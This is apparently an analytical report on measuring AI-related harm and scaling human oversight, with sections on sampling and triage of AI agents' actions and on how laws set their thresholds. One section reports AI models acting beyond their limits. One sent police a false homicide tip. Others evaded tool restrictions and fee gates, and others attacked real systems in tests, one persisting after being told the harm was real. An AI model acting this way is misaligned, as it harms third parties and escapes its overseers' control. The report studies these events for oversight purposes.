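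Suppose the strongest model handles 10% of all AI tasks and there are 200 incidents in a year. If harm follows use, about 20 of them should involve that model. If 80 do, the other models account for 120 incidents on 90% of the tasks, so the strongest model has six times as many incidents per task.

Timing is harder to interpret, because a release changes use and capability together. A new model attracts users, so a jump in recorded harms the following month could come from the extra use. If there is no jump, it may be because the people most likely to misuse the model don't have it yet. Comparing shares can also mislead, because people who save the strongest model for the hardest work, as Mowshowitz recommends, will make it look more dangerous even if it makes fewer mistakes than other models on the same task.

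### What the incident databases count

A non-profit organisation runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public. Most reports are news stories, and editors group those about the same event into one entry. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that works from news articles. Each entry includes an AI-written summary of the story and an explanation of why it is labelled an *incident*, in which harm occurred, or a *hazard*, which could plausibly lead to harm. A story can therefore be included even if no harm has occurred. *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (OECD, 2025) is based on a forecast by the credit company Experian that reported no specific incidents. *Tech Giants Warn of Surge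 in AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (OECD, 2026) is based on an open letter from more than 100 companies.

One could count only incidents and leave out hazards, but that relies on the monitor classifying each story correctly. The summary of the OECD's *AI Accelerates Cybersecurity Threats and Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) describes "a surge in data breaches" by hackers using tools such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but the explanation of the label states that "no actual harm is reported yet".

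Such entries could make the capability hypothesis look better supported than it is. Journalists write more about the dangers of AI when a strong new model comes out, so the number of entries could jump after a release even if nobody had been harmed.

### Why a rising count settles little

Neither database records how often people used AI without an incident, so the counts can't show whether incidents per use rose or fell. In a year when incidents rose by 56%, incidents per use would have fallen by 22% if use doubled, but risen by 42% if use grew by 10%.

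Many harms never reach a database. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) describes two surveys in which few victims said they had told the federal government or local police. In one survey, about one in ten adults said a scammer had deceived someone in their household in the past year. If 5% of victims reported a scam one year and 10% did so the next, the official count would double even if the number of scams stayed the same.

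It is also hard to decide what counts as one incident. News outlets published many stories about a single false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, so a count of articles would include the same event many times. But the company's own report on the matter covers four kinds of behaviour on several websites, so a database that gave the report one entry would understate what happened.

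### Attacks in which AI helped, and attacks it carried out

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a more specialised record, separates some of these effects. It lists 289 publicly reported cyberattacks since January 2023 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI, and it grades how much of each attack the AI ran, from assisting a person to running the attack on its own.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI assisted a person | AI ran part or all of the attack |
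|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 |

If the same pace continued for the rest of the year, the 2026 total would reach about 201, or 2.5 times the 2025 total. Attacks in which AI only assisted a person, for example by cloning a voice for a fraudulent call, would be up about 1.7-fold, close to the 1.5-fold growth in users of the large chatbots. But attacks that AI ran at least in part would be up almost sevenfold, which is faster than the growth in the world's capacity to run agents and closer to the growth in time horizons.

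This roughly fits the idea that familiar misuse increases with use and new kinds become possible as models improve. But the sevenfold figure starts from only 13 cases. Security firms may also have started looking harder for attacks run by AI, or publishing more of those they found. The record's maintainers warn that they count what people noticed and wrote up, rather than what happened. For 201 of the 289 attacks, they know of only one independent publisher.

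We can't compare shares from this record either, because the published reports name the model in only 119 cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies a year of real attacks by the techniques the attackers used. That helps a company decide what to defend against, but it doesn't show whether more of the attacks involved stronger models.

A rise in AI-assisted attacks may not mean a rise in attacks overall. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 data breaches, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Even if all 80 AI-assisted attacks recorded for 2025 were breaches, they would equal less than half a percent of that number. If criminals started using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, the number of recorded AI-assisted attacks could grow many times over while the number of breaches stayed the same.

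### What happened after Claude Fable 5

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what reporters find interesting. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* uses polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos from June and September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 around the time of the first poll. By the second poll, the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents had not detectably increased.

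Fable 5 was a good test of whether harm follows capability, because the models in its class were much better at hacking. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks to assess an earlier model in that class, Mythos Preview, and concluded that it was a major advance. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. If capability alone determined harm, one might have expected some increase in harm by September.

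But few people could use that ability freely. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic's safeguards can block a Fable 5 user's question about hacking and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to the US government, approved biology researchers and partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that three days after Fable 5 came out, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. The flat poll result is therefore for a capable model under strong restrictions. It fits the view that controls outside the model work, but it doesn't show what would have happened without them.

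Three months may also be too short for harms to show up in the records. Attackers have to learn what a model can do and build tools around it, and victims may not notice a break-in for some time. Defenders also had a head start in finding and fixing vulnerabilities that attackers could use. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing has found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity.

The number of severe vulnerabilities made public jumped in July 2026. Epoch AI attributes part of the jump to AI making flaws easier to find and suggests that more people may also have been looking. The count rose after stronger models arrived, as the capability hypothesis predicts, but it measures work rather than harm, since somebody has to assess and fix each flaw. The count also changes when people rescore old entries. Such revisions raised the monthly record from before Mythos from roughly 440 to roughly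 490.

The polls could also have missed a modest increase. Epoch AI's March 2026 poll on AI use had 2,021 respondents. If the two later polls were about as large and 10% of people reported an incident in June, the September figure would have had to be about 1.6 percentage points higher for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A rise from 10% to 11% could therefore have gone undetected.

More importantly, a poll of individuals misses some victims. If somebody breaks into a hospital's computers, its patients may never hear about it. Ordinary people mostly encounter scams, which don't require a leading model, as Puri's study of small models suggests. Scams were also very common before Fable 5. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), based on a survey of 4,682 adults in March and April, found that about nine in ten Americans had encountered a cyberattack or an attempted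 scam and that 17% had lost money to a scam. A few thousand more victims of more skilful attacks would be too few to show up in such a poll.

A much more alarming figure circulated in November. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) repeats a post on X that credits a "Rand Group" with an estimate of almost 10,000 cyber incidents a year, up from 3,500 six months earlier. The post links the rise to the launches of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The estimate could be right even though the polls were flat, since most of the victims might be companies. But a second-hand figure from social media deserves much less weight than Edelman's polls.

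### A low rate and a shared fault

Driverless cars are one of the few uses of AI with a good measure of usage, which is miles driven. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. According to the analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance.

Total harm still grows with distance, as road deaths did in the twentieth century. At their current crash rate, Waymo's cars would have as many injury crashes as those human drivers if they drove about 5.6 times as far. Over 270 million miles, injury rates can also be compared much more reliably than death rates. At the 2024 American average of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, so one or two more or fewer would change the comparison completely.

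On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so the episode did not add to its count of injury crashes, but the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

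The halt makes sense despite the low crash rate. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the others could make the same mistake, whereas another human driver may well read it correctly. The average over 270 million miles also doesn't show how the cars handle closed freeways, which they may rarely have encountered. Measuring that would require a rate per closure rather than per mile.

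In this case a more capable system made each mile safer, while more miles added to the total number of crashes. Wider deployment also took the cars onto another kind of road, which exposed a fault that the average rate hadn't revealed. The shared fault created a different kind of oversight work, because somebody had to find out why the software misread the closure and decide when the whole fleet could return. Reviewing more ordinary journeys would have been little help.

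### A small model and a false tip

Models that aren't the most capable can still cause serious embarrassment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a page-fetching tool. One model also submitted a sensitive form.

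That model was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms.

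On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips to the Philadelphia police. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", but the page did not describe the killer. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

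The case fits neither hypothesis neatly. It involved an ordinary model, as the argument from use predicts, but no customer was using it. The harm occurred because an automated process could access any page on the internet and its list of prohibitions had a gap. Requiring a person to approve each submission, or prohibiting form submissions, would probably have prevented it. Anthropic instead switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

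Stronger models caused more serious incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed more than 141,000 items, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic found four cases in a later, much larger search. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code, and Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four separate runs.

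All four cases occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had instructions to carry out attacks in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The overall rate of one case per 120 million transcripts therefore means little. The relevant rate is how often a model attacks real systems under those conditions, which is probably far higher.

The configuration error doesn't fully explain the attacks. When Anthropic later edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and notes that the models sometimes tried to stop the task.

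Anthropic rates the October cases, including the false tip, as significantly less severe than these. This is some evidence that severity follows capability even if frequency doesn't, since almost any model with access to a web form can send the police a false tip, but breaking into a company's systems takes skill. However, these are a handful of cases from one developer, which had chosen to give its strongest models the hacking tests.

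### Data that would separate the two hypotheses

A useful record would give the exact model behind each incident, the tools and permissions it had, how bad the harm was, and when it happened rather than when somebody reported it. It would also include the number of similar tasks that went well. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| What the AI could do | Older model | Stronger model |
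|---|---|---|
| Only read and draft | 20 harms in 1,000,000 tasks | 10 harms in 1,000,000 tasks |
| Change outside systems | 20 harms in 100,000 tasks | 40 harms in 100,000 tasks |

Here the stronger model causes half as many harms as the older one when both can only read and draft, but twice as many when they can change outside systems. Permission to change those systems makes the older model ten times as likely to do harm on a given task, and the stronger one 40 times as likely. Someone who saw only the totals, 40 harms for the older model and 50 for the stronger one, would conclude that the stronger model was slightly worse and would not see the effect of permissions.

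A developer could get even better evidence by giving a new model to a random half of its business customers a month early. The two groups would otherwise be alike, so any difference in harm would come from the new model and from the extra work customers gave it. The developer could measure that extra work from its logs. One month would be enough to compare common errors, but not rare disasters.

Developers are best placed to collect such data. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* includes their logs among the main sources of evidence because the logs show how attackers use hosted models. But attackers who run an open-weight model themselves leave no such logs, so a developer might see fewer attacks only because attackers had moved elsewhere. Developers also delete records. Forrester reports that Anthropic deletes traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 30 days in almost all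 cases. If a customer's agent had sent the false tip and nobody had noticed for 72 days, the transcript would probably have been gone.

The amount of searching also has to stay constant. A developer that examines 141,000 records one month and hundreds of millions in another will probably find more incidents the second time, even if its models behave the same way. Checking a random sample of the same size with the same method each month would avoid this problem for fairly common faults.

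A better test of Edelman's finding may come soon. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so they should match June's best public models in December 2026 or January 2027. Anyone will then be able to download models that capable and remove their safeguards. If Epoch AI repeats its poll through 2027, and somebody surveys companies with equal care, the results should show whether restricted access kept the numbers flat.

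## How can limited review cover more systems?

A company that adds agents faster than it can hire reviewers has to leave some actions unchecked. It can skip the actions that could do the least harm, or check only a random sample. It can also limit what the agents are able to do, have software do some of the checking, or have agents ask for help when they are unsure. All of these reduce the reviewers' work, but with most of them that work still grows in proportion to use.

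### Reviewing the costliest mistakes first

*Triage* means sorting actions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of four kinds, and reviewers catch every mistake in the actions they review. The figures are invented.

| Action | Actions a day | Error rate | Cost of an error | Minutes per review | Loss prevented per hour of review |
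|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal note | 6,000 | 2% | $5 | 1 | $6 |
| Change a customer record | 3,000 | 1% | $40 | 2 | $12 |
| Email a customer | 900 | 1% | $200 | 2 | $60 |
| Make a payment | 100 | 0.5% | $10,000 | 5 | $600 |

Reviewing everything would take about 238 hours a day. Reviewing only the emails and payments takes 38 hours and prevents $6,800 of the $8,600 in expected losses. If an hour of review costs $40, checking the notes and records costs more than it saves. Payments have the lowest error rate of the four categories, so a company that sent its reviewers wherever errors were most common would check payments last, even though they are among the most valuable to check.

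If the company doubles all four kinds of action, the 38 hours double too. They stay at 38 only if all the growth is in notes and record changes. But when companies get a better model, they tend to trust it with weightier work.

It can also be hard to tell which actions are harmless. If an agent enters the wrong bank details for a supplier, anyone can change them back, but if nobody does so before the next invoice is due, the payment goes to the wrong account. A company that treated all record changes as harmless would leave this one unchecked.

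### Limits that need no reviewer

Review makes mistakes less likely to get through, and limits on permissions cap the damage from those that do. If an agent can pay out at most $5,000 a day, a fault in its model can't lose the company more than that each day through payments, even if nobody reviews them. Larger payments go to a person for approval, which adds some delay and review work.

Limits on individual agents add up, though. If 400 agents share a fault and each can pay out $5,000 a day, they could lose $2 million in a day. A daily limit of $50,000 on their combined payments would stay the same however many agents the company added. It might block legitimate payments on a busy day, and somebody would have to deal with those.

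Numerical limits work best for harms that a computer can count. A company can cap the number of emails an agent sends, but it can't set a numerical limit on how misleading an email is.

### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose reviewers pick *n* cases at random, each independent of the others, and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of getting *n* clean cases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

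**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 500 clean cases, the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.6%. A system with a higher rate would produce 500 clean cases less than one time in 20.

The formula doesn't include the number of users, so the same 500 cases give the same 0.6% bound whether the system serves a thousand people or a million. Measuring an error rate therefore takes no more review as use grows. The bound does change with the review results and the reviewers' accuracy. If reviewers find one error in the 500 cases, it rises to about 0.95%. If they find none but would notice only 90% of errors, it is 0.67%.

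The harm possible at a given error rate grows with use. An error rate of 0.6% means six errors in a thousand uses and 6,000 in a million. To show that a million uses would produce no more than six errors, the company would need to review about 500,000 cases and find no errors. The effort needed to show that total harm stays below a fixed limit therefore grows in proportion to use.

Sampling also corrects few errors. If the error rate were 0.6%, the 500 reviews would catch about three of the 6,000 errors, and the rest would still reach customers. The sample is useful because it helps the company decide whether to improve the agent, restrict it or review more of its work.

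### When a sample misleads

Small random samples almost always miss rare disasters. If a system does something catastrophic once in a million uses, a random sample of 500 uses has a 0.05% chance of including a case. Over a million uses, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%.

A random sample can also miss a bad deployment among many good ones. Suppose an agent gets half of its cases wrong at one hospital because the records there are in an unusual format. If that hospital accounts for 0.1% of all use, a random sample of 500 cases would include at least one of these errors only about 22% of the time. To bound the error rate separately for each of 20 kinds of use, the company would need 500 error-free cases of each kind, or 10,000 in total. The number of cases to review therefore grows with the variety of uses, even though it doesn't grow with the total amount of use.

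Cases from the same place may not be independent either. If reviewers check ten cases from each of 50 clinics, and each clinic's cases are either all right or all wrong, they effectively have 50 observations rather than 500, and the bound is about 6%. When cases cluster like this, Chatrath and colleagues recommend using the whole patient, customer or site as the unit of analysis. They also recommend against counting repeated runs of one case as new cases.

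Finally, a sample's results apply only to the version of the system that produced it. If the company in the example updates its model six times a year and repeats the sample each time, it needs 60,000 reviews a year for its 20 kinds of use. At two minutes each, that is 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. A company with a million uses a year can afford this, but one with a few thousand can't.

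### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes acne prescriptions for adults without a visit to a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of review, based on the company's own account. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions and a physician reviews all of them afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a doctor.

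To move to the next stage, the company has to reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state.

The pilot combines sampling with triage and limits on permissions. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the system prescribes only topical treatments and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and covers only the services in the company's approved proposal. It also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service, which gives the company a reason to look for mistakes outside the sample.

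If 500 patients complete the pilot without a serious adverse event, the rate of such events is probably below 0.6%. That is reassuring for a small pilot, but it could still mean up to 6,000 serious events among a million patients. Doctors' decades of experience with these treatments give a better reason to expect few serious events. The pilot mainly has to show that the system chooses sensibly among the treatments.

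The 95% agreement target is less demanding than it sounds. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. Physicians may also agree more readily because they are judging a prescription the system has already written.

A fixed percentage is an awkward way to set the size of the final sample. At 200 prescriptions a month, the physician would review 20, and even if all 20 were fine, the error rate could be as high as 14%. At 100,000 a month, physicians would review 10,000, far more than needed to measure the rate. Review work per patient would be much lower than in the first stage, but total work would still grow in proportion to use. If physicians instead reviewed a fixed sample of 300 a month and found no errors, the error rate could be no higher than about 1%, however many more prescriptions there were.

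An earlier pilot suggests that the savings may take time. In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic use AI for what the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls "routine, guideline-based prescription renewals". According to Healthesystems, which tracks health regulation, the pilot starts with review in advance for the first 250 patients, then moves to review afterwards for the next 1,000, and finally to a monthly review of 5–10%. The results of the first five months came from the first stage, when doctors were still checking every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

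Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

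### Agents that report how sure they are

Random sampling treats every case alike. If an agent could detect when it was likely to be wrong, it could stop and refer the case to a person, and people could review only those cases. Chatrath and colleagues tested a simple version of this in their study of clinical audits. Each agent finished its audit and then reported its confidence. If its confidence fell below a threshold, the case would go to a clinician.

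To find the cheapest threshold that meets a target, their method, READY, calculates the joint reliability of human and agent as

**share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy after review**

For Claude Sonnet 5, this is 70.4% × 83.8% + 29.6% × 90%, or about 85.6%. The 90% is an assumption, since no clinicians reviewed the cases.

The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus the share of cases reviewed times the cost of a review. If the agent costs $1 per case and a review costs $20, Sonnet 5 costs $6.92 per case. GPT-5.4, which was almost equally accurate but needed 39.2% of its cases reviewed, costs $8.84.

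Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on 375 of the 750 cases and then tested it on the other 375. A system passed only if the lower end of its 95% confidence range on the second half was above the 76% target. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, at 10.9% of cases, and reached 76.2%, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. When they chose thresholds without a safety margin, only 46% of the combinations of system and target they tried passed on the second half. Aiming five percentage points above the target raised this to 95%.

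Some systems meet the target only if their reviewers are very good. GPT-5.6 Luna would fail if clinicians resolved fewer than 89% of the cases they received, while Sonnet 5 would still pass at 68%. A hospital with tired or hurried reviewers would be safer with Sonnet 5, even if both systems met the target when reviewers performed well.

A reliability of 76% is also low for medicine. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a clinician. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, because the safety margin raises a target of 85% to 90%, the most that reviewers were assumed to achieve. Still, it shows that an agent's requests for help save little work when the target is close to what the reviewers can achieve.

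### Dividing supervised work among tasks

A company with several kinds of work also has to decide how much of each to give to AI under supervision. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a rule for this from a mathematical model. The model assumes that doubling the supervised work of one kind quadruples its cost, and that supervision costs more where the agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Subject to a cap on how far the company trusts the agent with each kind of task, the amount of work to delegate is proportional to

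**s × √(s × (1 − s))**

where *s* is the share of tasks the agent gets right before anyone corrects it. Suppose an agent gets 30% of legal letters right, 75% of invoice codes and 99% of mail sorting. The formula gives 0.137, 0.325 and 0.099. If the company delegates 1,000 tasks under supervision and no cap applies, 245 should be letters, 579 invoice codes and 176 mail sorting.

Reviewers would have to redo most of the letters and would find almost nothing wrong with the mail, so Azevedo argues that their effort is most useful on tasks in between. The formula is highest at exactly 75%, but that peak comes from assumed costs, which nobody measured on real reviewers.

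More seriously, the basic rule doesn't account for how bad an error is. It would treat an agent making large payments the same as the mail-sorting agent if both had a 99% success rate. A company would do better to sort its tasks by consequence first and use the rule, if at all, among tasks with similar stakes. Azevedo tested the model only in simulations that share its assumptions, including one based on a reconstructed software project, and acknowledges that the main experiments didn't compare it with strong alternatives.

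The paper's warning about *masking* is more useful. Suppose an agent gets two thirds of its tasks right and reviewers fix 70% of its errors. Customers receive work that is 90% correct. A manager who sees only the delivered work may decide that the agent no longer needs much review, even though a third of the work would be wrong without it. Azevedo therefore recommends recording the agent's results before and after correction. Utah's pilot similarly compares the AI's prescriptions with the physicians' judgment before relaxing the review.

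To estimate how long a system can run before someone has to step in, Azevedo also suggests dividing its margin above the required quality by how fast its quality declines. A system that is four percentage points above its target and loses half a point a month can run for eight months. In the simulations, this formula overestimated the time by about 20%, so checking sooner would be sensible.

### When the checker is also an AI

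Automated checks are the most tempting way to cover more systems because a company can add them as fast as it adds agents. But an AI checker may share the faults of the agent it checks, an objection Catalini and colleagues also raise.

An agent's own confidence is the extreme case, since the same model does the work and judges it. Chatrath and colleagues' results show that even this check has some value. Given one correct and one incorrect audit, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was right in 72.5% of all cases and in 83.7% of the half it was most confident about, so about one in six of that half were still wrong. GPT-5.4 was more confident in the correct audit only 60% of the time. One Gemini model used just five different levels of confidence, and the only threshold that met the development target sent every case to a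 clinician.

A separate AI judge can have consistent biases. Azevedo cites research that found these judges favour longer answers, their own output and answers in particular positions. In one of Azevedo's simulations, several steps relied on a single earlier one. This shared dependence lowered average quality by less than 1%, but quality fell by 29% when the shared step failed, so a company that watched only the average would have had little warning of the larger drop.

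Evidence from ordinary deployments is mostly indirect. Neither curl's experience with AI reviewers nor VentureBeat's survey shows how often a checker misses the same errors as the agent it checks.

A company can estimate how many errors its AI checker misses by having people review a random sample of the work it passed. Suppose the checker passes 95,000 of 100,000 documents, and people find no errors in a random 500 of those. By the 3/n rule, probably no more than about 570 errors remain in the passed documents. This estimate holds even if the checker and the agent share faults, provided that people can recognise the errors. Reviewing only the 5,000 rejected documents would reveal false alarms but none of the errors that the checker missed.

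## Should rules attach to models, deployers or uses?

A law on AI has to define in advance which companies it binds. Legislators have done this by setting thresholds for the computation used to train a model, the revenue of its developer or the number of people it reaches, or by listing kinds of use. Each approach misses some systems that need a lot of oversight.

### What sets off a legal duty

A *compute threshold* is a legal trigger based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer can estimate this amount before training ends, and more computation usually produces a more capable model. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Its developer then has to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include loss of control,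 cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶ operations.

A fixed threshold for training computation becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. Suppose a model takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today, and better methods halve the computation needed each year. In two years, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10²⁵ operations, without exceeding the EU's threshold. The European Commission can respond by changing the threshold or by designating a particular model below it. It has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a decision. This matters for agents because a scaffold can add tools without further training.

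SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue cutoff and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A revenue cutoff spares start-ups, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies.

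The EU's Digital Services Act bases some duties on the number of users. An online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, has to assess the risks it creates for society, reduce them and pay for a yearly independent audit. Under the AI Act, the number of registered end users is only one of the criteria for designating a model, which are listed in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission also has to presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

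Finally, the AI Act imposes duties on *high-risk* systems, which it defines by their use. These are safety components in regulated products such as medical devices, and systems used in eight areas, including education, recruitment and the courts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for the eight areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

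The postponement also gives suppliers more time to release high-risk systems that will be exempt from the new requirements. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the rules start can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting them. A tool for screening job applicants could have ten customers in November 2027 and 10,000 a year later and still be exempt. The exemption ends if the supplier changes the design significantly, and systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

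### Two cases

Suppose a start-up with revenue of $40 million a year trains a modest general-purpose model using 10²⁴ operations. It sells agents that run on the model to 12,000 European firms, which use them to pay invoices and answer customers. Its contracts and instructions exclude all high-risk uses. One flaw in the model could affect all the firms on the same day.

Suppose a large Californian developer uses 10²⁷ operations to train a model far more capable than anything on sale. The company uses the model only internally, for its own research, and the model has access to the company's code and security systems.

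| Law and what it measures | Threshold or category | Applies from | Modest model in 12,000 firms | Capable model used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: training computation | More than 10²⁵ operations | August 2025 | No | Probably not |
| SB 53: training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | No | Yes |
| SB 53: developer's revenue | More than $500 million a year | January 2026 | No | Yes |
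| RAISE Act: developer's revenue | More than $500 million a year | January 2027 | No | Developer covered |
| SB 315: size of developer | Large frontier developers | January 2027, audits from 2028 | No | Developer covered |
| Digital Services Act: reach | 45 million monthly users in the EU | August 2023 | No | No |
| AI Act: reach, as a reason for designation | 10,000 registered business users in the EU, or number of end users | August 2025 | Possibly | No |
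| AI Act: area of use | Eight areas, such as recruitment | December 2027 | Only if a firm changes the use | No |
| AI Act: regulated products | Safety components | August 2028 | No | No |

The Digital Services Act and the product rules cover neither case. Even if the start-up's agents wrote to 45 million people a month, they would not be an online platform or a search engine.

The main way the modest model could be classed as posing systemic risk is through a designation by the Commission. Its 12,000 business users exceed the threshold of 10,000, but that doesn't decide the classification. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the Commission might struggle to justify designating a modest one. Without a designation, the start-up mainly has to give companies that build on its model the information they need to comply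 with the law. The 12,000 firms have to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus made clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

A firm can also bring itself under the high-risk rules by accident. If it uses its invoice agent to rank job applicants, it changes the system's purpose and takes on the duties of a provider, the company legally responsible for the system's design. The original provider normally has to supply documents, information about known faults and access for testing. But the start-up that provided this agent has clearly ruled out such uses, so it doesn't have to help. From December 2027, a small firm could therefore have to meet demanding technical requirements for a model it knows very little about.

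The AI Act largely doesn't cover the internal model because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), "putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system in the EU. Everyday business use of the model by European staff might therefore fall outside the exemption, but the Californian research would not.

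SB 53 fits this case much better. A large developer's framework has to cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and the developer has to send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state, normally every three months. Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer therefore has to judge whether, for example, a model that weakens the company's own security checks could eventually do that much harm, and the state may not hear about the problem if the developer judges wrongly.

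### The case for rules on developers

Few developers make leading models, so a regulator can get to know each one. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 model providers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. If each of the 24 spent 2,000 hours a year on safety tests, they would spend 48,000 hours in total. If the start-up's 12,000 customers each spent 20 hours repeating a simpler test of the same model, they would spend 240,000 hours and probably learn less.

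A developer can also fix every copy it hosts at once, and some safeguards work better inside the model. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues note that one developer can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than hundreds of companies that each build their own filter. Only the developer can act before a model's release, and if the model is never released, there is nobody else to regulate.

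The main objection to attaching rules to models is that developers can't foresee every set of tools and permissions that customers will give a model. A test of the start-up's model would not reveal that one customer had removed the limit on payments. Rules based on compute also miss small models that are good enough for fraud. Lowering the compute threshold to catch them would also block ordinary work such as spam detection, as Puri found.

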